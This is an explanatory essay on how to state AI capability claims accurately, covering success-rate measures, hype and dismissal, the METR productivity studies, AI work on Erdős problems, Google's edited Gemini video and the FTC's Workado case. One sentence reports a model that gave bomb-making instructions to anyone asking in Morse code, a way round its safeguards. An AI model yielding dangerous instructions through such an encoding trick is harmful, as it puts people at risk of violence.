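# Describing AI capabilities in plain language for policymakers and the public

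## What a capability claim has to say

Ministers, judges, hospital managers and voters make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI) but seldom build or test it, so they depend on developers, academic researchers, journalists and government bodies to describe what current systems can and cannot do. These descriptions are made up of capability claims, which are statements that a named system can or cannot do a named task. "Capability" here means what a system can do under stated conditions, whether or not anyone uses it that way.

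Most of the systems in dispute are general-purpose. Earlier AI products usually did one task, such as flagging suspicious card payments. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025), defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and competently performs many distinct tasks. Chatbots run on such models, as do AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps with tools such as a web browser.

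Nobody writes down in advance everything that a general-purpose model will be able to do. A payroll program starts from a specification, a list of the functions it must perform, and a tester can check each one. General-purpose models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the science by more than 100 experts. The developer picks the data, the training method and the amount of computing power, and afterwards has to find out what the result can do. *CAPE* (2025), a proposal for writing requirements in a form that a machine can check, puts the contrast sharply: software engineers have specifications and test suites, while language models come with "benchmarks, preferences, and hope". (A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing systems.)

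Some abilities are therefore discovered late. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a flaw found only after its release. Learning from data also changes what evidence refutes a capability claim. One wrong payslip proves that a payroll program has a bug, but a learned model makes occasional mistakes by its nature. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) therefore recommends measuring a model's failure rate rather than declaring it faulty after a single error.

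AI abilities also don't go together the way people expect. In July 2025, models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, yet in February 2026 Bengio and colleagues still listed counting the objects in a picture among the weaknesses of leading systems. Researchers call such a profile jagged, meaning that a system is strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find similar or easier. An employer can infer a good deal about a human candidate from one hard exam, but a jagged system that passes a hard test may still fail at easier tasks, and one that fails an easy test may still succeed at harder tasks.

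### The parts of a complete claim

"AI can do your taxes" leaves out almost everything a capability claim should include. A complete claim includes the system and date, the task, the tools and number of attempts allowed, the success rate, the people the system was compared with, the cost, and who ran the test. In an invented example, version 3 of a system filled in 83 of 100 made-up household tax returns without error in March 2026, using a web browser and one attempt per return. Five practising accountants averaged 91 on the same returns. The computing cost about $4 a return, and a university group ran the test with the developer's funding. A minister's briefing often won't have room for all of this. Leaving out a detail does no harm if the reader would guess it correctly, but readers do so less often than writers suppose.

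The date matters because capability claims become outdated. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues listed independent multi-day projects among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do. On 5 March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) pointed to agents that had written a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a computer can run) and ported a large video game, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra, who works at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, was also revising her own seven-week-old forecast. She added that the projects had very exact instructions and imperfect results. The two statements conflict much less when the tasks are specified.

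Naming the task includes explaining the words used to describe it. Researchers use "predict" or "reason" more narrowly than the public does. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) advises colleagues who speak to journalists to explain such words in context and describe the test behind them.

Researchers use the term elicitation for the prompts, tools, time and attempts that testers give a system to bring out its best performance. Elicitation greatly affects results. Bengio and colleagues reproduce a measurement in which one model did substantially better on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions when it had more computing time for each answer. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes abilities that are latent in a model, which the right prompt can bring out, from abilities that are absent until developers train for them. A failed test looks the same in either case,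 so a claim that a system cannot do something needs to state the test conditions at least as much as a claim that it can.

Comparisons between AI and people mislead when they don't specify which people. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) describes Microsoft's 2018 announcement that its software translated Chinese into English as accurately as humans. Outside researchers soon found that the software no longer matched humans when they compared it with expert translators, or when they let judges see whole documents instead of single sentences. The same paper reports that across 81 non-randomised studies comparing medical image-reading software with clinicians, the median number of clinicians per study was four.

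The first details that summaries leave out are what a result cost and who measured it. If a system scores higher with more computing time, a public office needs to know the price to judge whether it could afford that performance. The measurer matters because a developer has an interest in the result and some choice over which results to publish. Independent testing would help, but Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies hold internal systems more capable than any that outsiders can access. For those systems, the developer's word may be the only evidence, and anyone making a claim about them should say so.

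### One system, three true sentences

The success rate causes the most trouble, because "how often does it succeed?" can have several correct answers. Suppose a system is given 100 tasks. It always solves 40 of them and has a 50% chance of solving each of the other 60 on each try. With one try per task, it will solve the 40 and about 30 of the others, for an average success rate of 70%.

Suppose the system now gets ten tries at every task. On a task it solves half the time, the chance that it fails all ten tries is one half multiplied by itself ten times, or 1 in 1,024. It will therefore solve nearly every task at least once, 99.94 out of 100 on average. Ten successes in a row on such a task are just as unlikely as ten failures, so on average it will solve 40.06 tasks on all ten tries.

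| What the tester counts | Result | The sentence in the news |
|---|---|---|
| Successes with one try per task | 70% | "The system solves 70% of the tasks." |
| Tasks with at least one success in ten tries | nearly 100% | "The system can solve almost all the tasks." |
| Tasks with ten successes in ten tries | about 40% | "The system reliably solves 40% of the tasks." |

All the sentences are true, but a reader who saw them in different newspapers would picture three different systems. Researchers write the at-least-once measure as pass@k and the every-time measure as pass^k, where k is the number of tries. The arithmetic assumes that the tries are independent, so a system that misreads a question the same way every time gains less from repetition.

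The average also hides whether a system solves the same tasks each time. A system that always solves the same 70 tasks and never solves the other 30 also averages 70%, but giving it more tries changes nothing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called "outcome consistency" that distinguishes the two systems. It is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the system's success rate on each task. The value for a task is 1 if the system always or never solves it, and 0 if the system solves it half the time. Outcome consistency is 0.40 for the coin-tossing system and 1 for the steady one.

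The figure a reader needs depends on who catches the failures. A programmer with an automatic check can discard nine bad attempts and keep the tenth, but a benefits office decides each application only once. In a hypothetical example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if it acts alone.

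Real systems show a similar spread. Cotra reports that METR's test collection held 19 software tasks estimated to take a person more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Reliability, meaning how often a system succeeds when it repeats the same or similar tasks, has grown more slowly than capability. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran every task five times on two benchmarks, one of general assistant work and one of simulated customer service. Models that could solve a task often failed to solve it again, and many did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains in customer service and hardly any in assistant work. The researchers acknowledge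 that two benchmarks with one software set-up each provide limited evidence, and the study does not cover newer models.

A run of failures also leaves some uncertainty. If a system fails 128 times in 128 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. This figure comes from a rule of thumb that *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) applies, in which three divided by the number of tries gives the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. At a 2% success rate, a thousand tries would produce about 20 successes on average.

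Ordinary language already has words for these differences. "Can" requires success under stated conditions, often enough to rule out a lucky guess. "Reliably does" requires repeated trials and a rate. "Is used for" requires records of what people do with the system, and those records do not support either of the other claims. According to Raji and colleagues, New York's transport authority went ahead with a facial recognition programme after a pilot with a reported error rate of 100%. Claims about effects need separate evidence. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms and found that AI coding tools made programmers more productive, but that the gains did not fully carry over to the firms' software output. With AI agents, the extra code built up waiting for people to review it.

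### Hype and dismissal

Hype and dismissal are both claims stronger than their evidence supports. Hype overstates what a system can do, while dismissal overstates its inability or unimportance. Neither label depends on the speaker's motive or on later events. An unsupported claim about today's systems is still hype even if next year's systems can do what it describes.

In 2022, Raji and colleagues criticized the "functionality assumption", the habit of debating whether an AI product is fair, explainable or open to misuse without first asking whether it works. They found it among scholars and policymakers as well as vendors. They argue that a product that does not work offers little benefit for a government to weigh against its harms, and has no claim to a place on the market. To show that the question matters in practice, they searched a public collection of more than 800 AI incidents and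 controversies and identified 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. Some of the products were meant to do something impossible, such as detecting criminality from a face. Others were badly engineered, failed in conditions their designers had not foreseen, or had been misdescribed by their sellers.

Public bodies bought many of these products, and the people they serve were harmed. Michigan's MIDAS system wrongly flagged more than 20,000 cases as unemployment benefit fraud. Brian Russell, one of the accused, had to file for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him. Indiana's governor persisted with a $1.4 billion contract for a welfare system that increased denials of applications by 54%. The problem with Rekognition, a face-matching product that Amazon marketed to police, was a missing condition about the confidence threshold.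 The American Civil Liberties Union ran it at the default setting and got 28 false matches between members of Congress and a database of arrest photographs. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95% or 99%, although its own promotional material had used 80% or 85%.

Hype can also harm AI research years later. In 1973 a British report by James Lighthill concluded that no part of AI had produced the impact its researchers had promised. Wilson, following the computer scientist James Hendler, counts the funding cuts of that decade among the causes of the "AI winter" of the 1980s, when support for the field collapsed.

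Raji and colleagues chose their 283 cases because they were failures, so the cases cannot show what share of AI products fail. All the cases also predate the general-purpose chatbots that became popular from late 2022, so it is dismissive to cite them as proof that a 2026 system does not work.

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) had already documented that mistake among researchers who study language software. In 2017, Jia and Liang used a simple automatic method to alter the passages in a reading test in a way that fooled the software but not people. The best system they tried fell from a score of 81 to 39 on the harder of two altered versions. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on the same version, but other researchers kept citing the 2017 result as a fact about "current deep learning systems". Bowman also sampled ten papers at random from the analysis track of a 2021 conference.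 None examined a model from after the summer of 2019, and five looked only at BERT, a Google model from 2018. The choice of model made a great difference. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later model of nearly identical design, scored 96%.

Developers work to reproduce a model's successes in the next model and to get rid of its failures, so a new system will probably share an older one's successes but may not share its failures. Bowman does not accuse anybody of bad faith in reporting old failures, since careful analysis takes time. He proposes that anyone who reports a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is significantly weaker than the best available, and whether somebody designed the test to trick it.

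Dismissing what an AI system can do harms policymaking in two ways. Some critics play down a system's abilities in the hope of discouraging its use, but an official who watches it do useful work every day will stop believing them, even when they correctly warn that it is biased. Also, a government that thinks the technology does not work has no reason to prepare for the consequences if it does.

### One experiment, two wrong headlines

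One research project produced examples of both errors in the spring of 2026. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source programmers did 246 tasks in their own projects, with AI allowed on a randomly chosen set of tasks. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster. METR started again in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers. The following February, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they did not trust the results. Ten programmers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and the new recruits 4% less. But the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more for the first group, and from 15% less to 9% more for the second.

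The sample had also become skewed, because between 30% and 50% of the programmers withheld some tasks they did not want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. Both probably led the study to underestimate the gains from AI. METR thought it likely that AI was speeding programmers up more than it had a year before, but called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much.

By early April, posts were hyping METR's February 2026 update, announcing that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) set out to correct that reading. On 13 April another blog post, *METR's February 2026 Update* (2026), erred toward dismissal by presenting an old result, that developers were 19% slower, as the update's finding.

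More often, writers leave out the date. A Chinese news item of July 2026, Sina's *AI写代码导致开发者效率下降19%* (2026), gave the slowdown in its headline and summary without mentioning that the tools were more than a year old. Bengio and colleagues also cite the slowdown without dating the tools, though they set it beside several studies that found gains. In *What AI code costs you after it is written*, Vonk (2026) complained in October that the 19% is still cited without the follow-up, and recommended using the 2025 trial more narrowly, as evidence that programmers are poor judges of their own speed. That seems right, and it is a good reason to state in a claim whether someone timed the work or asked the workers to estimate their own speed.

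A short summary can avoid both errors by saying, "AI tools from early 2025 slowed a small group of experienced programmers working on their own projects. Tools from late 2025 probably helped more, but METR could not say by how much."

### What "value-neutral" means here

That last description is also value-neutral in the limited sense that its wording does not presuppose that the capability is welcome or alarming. Alarm can inflate a claim as easily as enthusiasm can. Raji and colleagues borrow Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a vendor's boasts and turns them into warnings. Vinsel's example is disinformation researchers who accepted companies' claims about how far recommendation software can steer shoppers and voters.

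Suppose a system finds 12 unknown security flaws in a widely used program in one day. Calling this "a breakthrough for security" or "a new weapon for hackers" adds a judgement to the finding. A neutral sentence gives the number of flaws, the program, the time, the cost and the tester, and leaves the consequences to another sentence with its own evidence. Human-like verbs such as "understands" can also imply a judgement. People disagree about whether any description can be entirely free of values, but a description can be neutral in the working sense without meeting that standard. Nor does neutrality require a compromise between enthusiasts and sceptics, so the neutral description of a system that succeeds 99 times in 100 is that it nearly always succeeds.

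## Demonstrations, announced feats and viral failures

Most people first learn about a new AI capability from a single case, such as a video of a system at work, an announcement that it has solved a famous problem, or a screenshot of a silly mistake. A single case can settle some claims about what AI can do, but it is almost useless for evaluating others.

### What one case can prove

A genuine success shows that something is possible. If a system proves a theorem that nobody had proved before, the claim that AI cannot prove new theorems is false, however many other theorems the system has failed to prove. This holds only if the system really did the work, under conditions the audience knows, and luck is an implausible explanation. Random guessing would not produce a twenty-page proof, but it answers a four-option multiple-choice question correctly a quarter of the time, so one correct answer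 to such a question shows little.

A single success doesn't show how often the system succeeds, how much a success costs, or what else the system can do. A low success rate matters less for proving a theorem, which only has to be done once, than for reading medical scans.

Unreported attempts make the success rate even harder to guess. Suppose a system succeeds at a task 5% of the time, and its developer tries the task 50 times, publishes a success and doesn't mention the failures. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail is 0.95^50, or about 8%, so the developer has about a 92% chance of getting at least one success to show. A system that succeeds 95% of the time would be almost certain to produce one. Viewers are therefore almost as likely to see an impressive video from the bad system as from the good one, and they learn very little from it. If the developer had instead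 announced a single attempt in advance and made it in public, the good system would have been 19 times as likely to succeed as the bad one.

The public can get a misleading picture of what an AI system can do even if nobody is dishonest. If 50 people each try a task once, and those who fail don't think the result is worth posting, the public sees only the successes.

The same arithmetic applies to failures. A system that succeeds 95% of the time has about a 92% chance of failing at least once in 50 attempts. One that makes a ridiculous mistake in one of every thousand conversations will make about ten in 10,000 conversations, enough for users to share a new screenshot every day for a week. A single failure refutes the claim that a system never fails, and a single success refutes the claim that it never succeeds, but neither shows how often the system fails. Screenshots also tend to omit the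 version of the system, the full prompt, and whether the system failed again when asked the same question.

People also read too much into failures when they hold AI to a standard they would not apply to themselves. Wilson's example is a 2025 paper by Shojaee and colleagues, which argued that certain language models cannot think because their accuracy collapsed on complex tasks. As Wilson points out, human brains also have limits on the complexity they can handle, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot think.

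### The Erdős problems

In October 2025, AI hype over a set of mathematical problems was followed within days by dismissal. Paul Erdős, a prolific Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left hundreds of open problems, some obscure and some famous. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, tracks them on a website.

The mathematician Mark Sellke posted that OpenAI's GPT-5 had found solutions to ten Erdős problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, left out the words "listed as open" when he repeated the news. His post, since deleted, announced "solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", as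 Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025) reported. The Decoder explained that "open" on Bloom's site means only that he does not know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed.

Finding the existing solutions was useful in itself. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), a collection of case studies published the next month, lists the work on Erdős problems under "Deep literature search". An accurate post would have said that GPT-5 had found existing solutions to ten problems that a specialist had believed open.

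The mockery also went too far. In *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2025) was right that the answers came from existing work, but also took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to "super-intelligent machines" was "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was evidence that an executive had been careless, but it was no evidence that GPT-5 or its successors could not prove anything new, because a literature search does not test that.

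On 4 January 2026, less than eleven weeks after the column, GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof of a tightened version of Erdős problem 728. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, judged that AI had solved the problem "more or less autonomously" after some initial feedback, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*. Later that month, Neel Somani used the same model to solve problem 281.

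Tao also warned against reading too much into these successes. According to The Decoder, he said that mathematicians have never seriously studied many of the easier problems, so one that has been open for 50 years has not necessarily had 50 years of work put into it. Failures also rarely get published. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* describes a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven tracked AI attempts, including failures. The success rate was 1% to 2%, with most successes on easier problems. At 1.5%, one attempt at each of 650 open problems would yield about ten solutions, enough for months of news stories.

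The spring's solutions were harder to explain by saying that mathematicians had neglected the problems. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) describes how Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of one problem and got a significant solution. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Bloom, who had exposed the October claim, was persuaded. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe many of the Erdős problems that AI has solved as obscure, with solutions that slightly modify known techniques. But they describe three, including unit distance, as famous problems on which mathematicians had written numerous papers, and call the solution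 of these problems "a watershed moment".

Announcements continued through the summer. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) listed new results in fields from high-dimensional geometry to lattice cryptography. Such a list shows a wide range of ability but gives no success rate, and Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". They also note, partly following Tao, that announcements often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance, and that nobody has run different models on the same problems. It can also be unclear how much of a solution had already been published, as it was in October 2025.

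To measure how often AI models succeed, the researchers selected 68 conjectures in advance from the 652 Erdős problems still open in August 2026. Five models got one attempt at each, with no human help and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A solution counted only if it passed a check in Lean, software that verifies every step of a proof. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, and the other four models settled none. The researchers then made more attempts with Astra, less systematically and with larger budgets, which brought its total to five.

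| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| No. 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| No. 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| No. 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| No. 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

An announcement could have listed all five results without showing that Astra settles No. 74 reliably and No. 548 only occasionally, which only repeated attempts reveal. Astra also failed to settle another 56 conjectures in a total of 172 attempts. Computing for the whole effort cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each conjecture settled. Whether a result counts as a success also depends on the stated conditions. Erdős problem No. 1 dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest on the site. Astra's first disproof of it cost $405, so a benchmark with a $300 limit would record a failure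 even though an announcement could present the result as a historic success.

These figures also went out of date quickly. By late October Epoch AI (2026), the research group that runs the benchmark, listed 17 of the conjectures as solved, counting solutions by people as well as by AI. Anyone who still cites the October 2025 blunder as proof that AI can only look up mathematics is ignoring evidence that Bloom himself accepts.

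### Google's edited video

Even genuine outputs from an AI system can mislead. On 6 December 2023, Google introduced its Gemini model with a video in which Gemini seemed to chat aloud with a person while watching their hands. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, shared the video and said the best way to understand Gemini's capabilities was "to see them in action", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged*.

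In one scene that TechCrunch compared with Google's documentation, a hand silently makes a series of gestures and Gemini quickly identifies the game as rock, paper, scissors. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a Google blog post published the same day, gives the actual prompt, which combined a single picture of all three gestures with a typed question and the words "Hint: it's a game." When Chen gave it the fist alone, Gemini described a person knocking on a wooden door. For a trick with a ball and three shuffled cups, Chen typed out the starting positions and supplied two worked examples before Gemini tracked a third swap. Chen acknowledged that Gemini did not always succeed and sometimes made mistakes when two empty cups were swapped.

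A Google spokesperson confirmed that the team had used still frames and text prompts. Assembly's *Google Faces Backlash for Fabricating AI Interactivity*, drawing on Olson's reporting for Bloomberg, adds that the researchers picked the best exchanges and edited them together with a synthetic voice.

Google disclosed some of this. The law firm Kelley Drye's commentary, *Google Unlists Gemini Video After NAD Inquiry*, quotes the video's opening caption, "Sequences shortened throughout." A note below the video, which viewers saw only if they clicked "more", said that Google had reduced the delays and shortened Gemini's answers. Neither notice mentioned the still images or the hints, although a link beside the note led to the blog post.

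In Fortune's *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (2023), Google vice-president Sissie Hsiao defended the Gemini video as "completely real", though with parts shortened. TechCrunch accepted that Gemini appeared to have generated the responses, but objected that the video misled viewers about speed, accuracy and the "fundamental mode of interaction". They can both be right, because the outputs showed that Gemini could name a game from pictures and a hint, while the video suggested the much stronger claim that it could follow live action and speech without a hint.

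The National Advertising Division, a US self-regulatory body for advertising, opened an inquiry into whether the video accurately showed Gemini's performance. Nine months after the launch, BBB National Programs announced in *Following National Advertising Division Inquiry, Google Voluntarily Unlists Video Demonstrating Google Gemini* (2024) that Google had agreed to remove the stand-alone video from search results and keep it viewable only with the blog post. The division never ruled on the claims. Kelley Drye advised other companies that demonstrations should reflect a product's real-life performance and that advertisers should clearly disclose any edits that matter.

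### Demonstrations for lawmakers

CivAI, a US non-profit founded in 2023, builds live demonstrations that are harder to rig because the viewer can supply the material. In May 2025 it presented to legislative staff in Sacramento, and California assemblymember Josh Lowenthal volunteered as the target. Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers* describes simulated phishing emails (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or money), compromising fake images, and invented news articles that make their subjects look scandalous. The software uses information it finds about people online, such as their LinkedIn profiles. Lowenthal called the presentation "a wake-up call for policymakers" and the clones of his voice and image "strikingly accurate".

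CivAI's co-founder Siddharth Hiregowdara told Government Technology that the group had trained no models of its own and was "stringing together publicly available stuff". This matters a great deal for policy because it makes the demonstration evidence of what an ordinary fraudster with some technical skill could do, not only a leading laboratory. But CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* restricts the cybersecurity demonstrations to approved organisations to prevent misuse, which makes it harder for outsiders to test them. The National Cybersecurity Alliance hosts a public demonstration. The user picks a public figure, the software searches public information for that person's weaknesses and writes them a phishing email, and a notice explains that everything is simulated.

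AI Digest, a website run by the charity Sage, offers interactive explainers for policymakers and the public, with the stated aim of letting readers draw their own conclusions. Its *Interactive AI explainers* page lists readers at the US Department of Energy and at DSIT, the British government's technology department. Sage has also offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 to people who analyse the data from its AI Village, a public experiment with AI agents. Sharing the data helps with the selection problem because outsiders can look at the dull and unsuccessful stretches as well as the highlights.

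Other organisers openly seek legislation. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, brought teams from 14 universities to a US House of Representatives office building, where Congressional staff and Representative Bill Foster tried tools that designed viruses and faked voices. A team from MIT AI Alignment showed a system that collects public data about businesses, telephones them and converses in a synthetic voice. The Center was confident that the exhibition would help persuade Congress to legislate. CivAI's founders told Pluribus News that they don't pitch specific policies to lawmakers, but the group does take public positions, and its *Press* page lists an August 2026 opinion article titled "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster". (Anyone can download an open-weight model.) Organisers' political aims affect which capabilities an audience sees, just as a vendor's sales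 targets do, although they don't make the demonstrations false. Lawmakers who see only frauds and viruses will come away with a lopsided picture of AI.

The evidence that these events work is mostly testimony. Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, showed CivAI's tool to election officials in all 15 of the state's counties and said that more people now tell him, "Oh wow, I really get it now." The closest measurement comes from a talk rather than a demonstration. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a Harvard talk and discussion on whether AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The median estimate of that risk, if AI development went ahead unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%, and people who knew less about the subject changed their estimates more. The rise does not show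 that the estimates became more accurate, which is the effect worth measuring for a capability demonstration. Organisers could ask viewers before and after a demonstration how often a system succeeds at a task, and compare the answers with test results.

### Vivid cases against statistics

In 1982 the psychologists Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments and found little support for the intuitive idea that vividness makes information more persuasive. Concrete wording, pictures and video mostly made no difference to people's judgements. Individual case histories did often outweigh statistics, but Taylor and Thompson suspected that this was because people neglect statistics, not because the cases were vivid.

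Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, compared stories directly with statistics. In 1997, Mike Allen and Raymond Preiss found that statistics were slightly more persuasive. The correlation was about 0.10, which means that the average person who saw statistics was more persuaded than about 58% of the people who saw a story. In 2015, Zebregs and colleagues found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, while stories had more influence on what people intended to do. In 2020, Freling and colleagues found that the result depends on emotion. Stories were more persuasive when the subject was a severe threat, a health problem or something that affected the audience personally, and statistics were more persuasive otherwise.

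Freling and colleagues found that stories have the strongest effect when the subject is threatening and personal. CivAI's demonstrations are both, as when a cloned voice begs a viewer's relatives for money. *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports two experiments on personalisation itself, in which participants worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different policies. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about science funding, and the other, with 894, was about the cybersecurity of satellites. Writing the story made the risk feel closer than reading an expert's short account of the same topic, by 0.36 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.38 in the second. The average story-writer felt closer to the risk than about 64% of those who read the expert's account.

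Support for the policies rose less consistently. It increased by 0.54 standard deviations for satellite security but by only 0.16 for science funding, which was not a statistically significant difference from people who had written about something unrelated. A briefing can make a risk feel close without changing what people want done about it, and how close a risk feels is not a measure of how large it is.

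Some vivid evidence contains no claim about what AI can do. In August 2026 Elon Musk posted a chart of steeply rising blue bars with the comment "AI is a supersonic tsunami". The chart had no vertical axis. Novak (2026), in *No One Knows What the Hell Elon Musk's AI Graph Means*, found a nearly identical chart from the investor Paul Graham, who had suggested that it showed an unnamed company's revenue.

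### What to disclose with a demonstration

Demonstrations still belong in briefings, because a percentage leaves out things that officials need to know. If a voice-cloning program scores 90% on a similarity test, a legislator can't tell from the score whether the clone would fool their family. After hearing it, they can judge that better than the tester can. Wilson, citing research on how scientists talk about AI to the public, notes that performance figures can also put people off. Lucas Hansen, CivAI's other founder, says in the Hermiston Herald's *Cybersecurity group put me through shocking cyberattack demo* that policymakers have heard the abstract warning "a bajillion times". Hiregowdara hopes that policy will reflect "the actual present state of the technology rather than some outdated impression of it", which is a good argument for showing people current systems.

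CivAI goes too far in calling its evidence "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". Interaction shows that the tool worked on the user's own material, but not how often criminals use such tools or how many people would fall for the result. Still, letting the audience choose the material guards against cherry-picking and can yield a rough success rate. Suppose 30 staff members try a program on their own voices and it works for all of them. The true failure rate for similar people is then probably below 10%, by the rule of thumb that divides three by the number of tries. If the organiser instead prepares one clone in advance, the audience sees only a single result that the organiser chose.

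When the organiser chooses the material, the audience needs to know how many attempts it took and what happened in the others. It also needs the exact inputs, any editing or human help, and the time and cost. The most useful addition is often a failure on a similar task, such as Gemini's error when two empty cups were swapped. These disclosures can be short. Google could have put this caption on its rock, paper, scissors scene: "We gave Gemini a picture of all three gestures and a typed hint that they were a game. We added the voice." A person who posts an AI system's mistake should give readers much the same information, including the version and whether the mistake happened again.

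### What US law requires of an advertised capability

Companies that sell AI products in the United States also have a legal duty to be honest about their evidence. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive advertising, announced a settlement with Workado. The company had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In independent testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, a rate the FTC's consumer protection director compared to a coin toss.

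The advertisement did not say what kind of text its accuracy claim covered. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the developers had trained or adjusted the underlying model to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly submitted marketing copy. The 53% figure is the tool's accuracy on non-academic text written by AI. A customer who believed the advertisement would have expected about two mistakes in 100 such texts, but the test result implies about 47.

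The FTC's complaint alleged that the claim was false or misleading, or that Workado lacked the evidence to support it when making it, so the case did not depend on proving the figure false. The second ground matters throughout this section because it means a company cannot advertise first and then look for a favourable test. Under the order, any claim Workado makes about how well its detection products work must not be misleading and must be supported by "competent and reliable evidence" that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". The company must keep that evidence and post a description of it on its website within a day of making the claim. The FTC later approved the order by three votes to none.

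The case ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the allegations, and the order binds only Workado. The same statute applies to other advertisers, but it doesn't specify how many trials an accuracy figure needs or who should run them. The law firm Crowell & Moring's client note *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says that the standards of evidence for AI performance claims are still developing, and predicts that companies will have to provide information about how they trained and tested their models.

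## Benchmark scores and composite indices

A benchmark avoids the main weakness of a demonstration because the tester chooses the tasks before the system runs and counts failures as well as successes. But turning the results into a headline involves many choices that readers rarely hear about.

OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported that the model "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4 with a 98% score". A benchmark is saturated when top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. The figure is accurate (97.6%, rounded up), but few readers could say what Astra did to get it.

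### From test to headline

FrontierMath is a collection of original problems by mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. A typical problem in the collection takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. The model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a number or a formula, and a computer checks it. The benchmark doesn't test writing proofs or deciding which questions are worth asking, which are also part of a mathematician's work. Someone who hears only that AI scored 98% on "research-level mathematics" wouldn't know that these skills weren't tested.

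Astra's score of 3% on Epoch's Erdős benchmark can instead understate its mathematical ability, because writing the required Lean proof can be a huge job in itself, as Epoch AI explained in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. Epoch described AI breakthroughs on such problems as "real but still fairly uncommon", which is a better description than either percentage alone.

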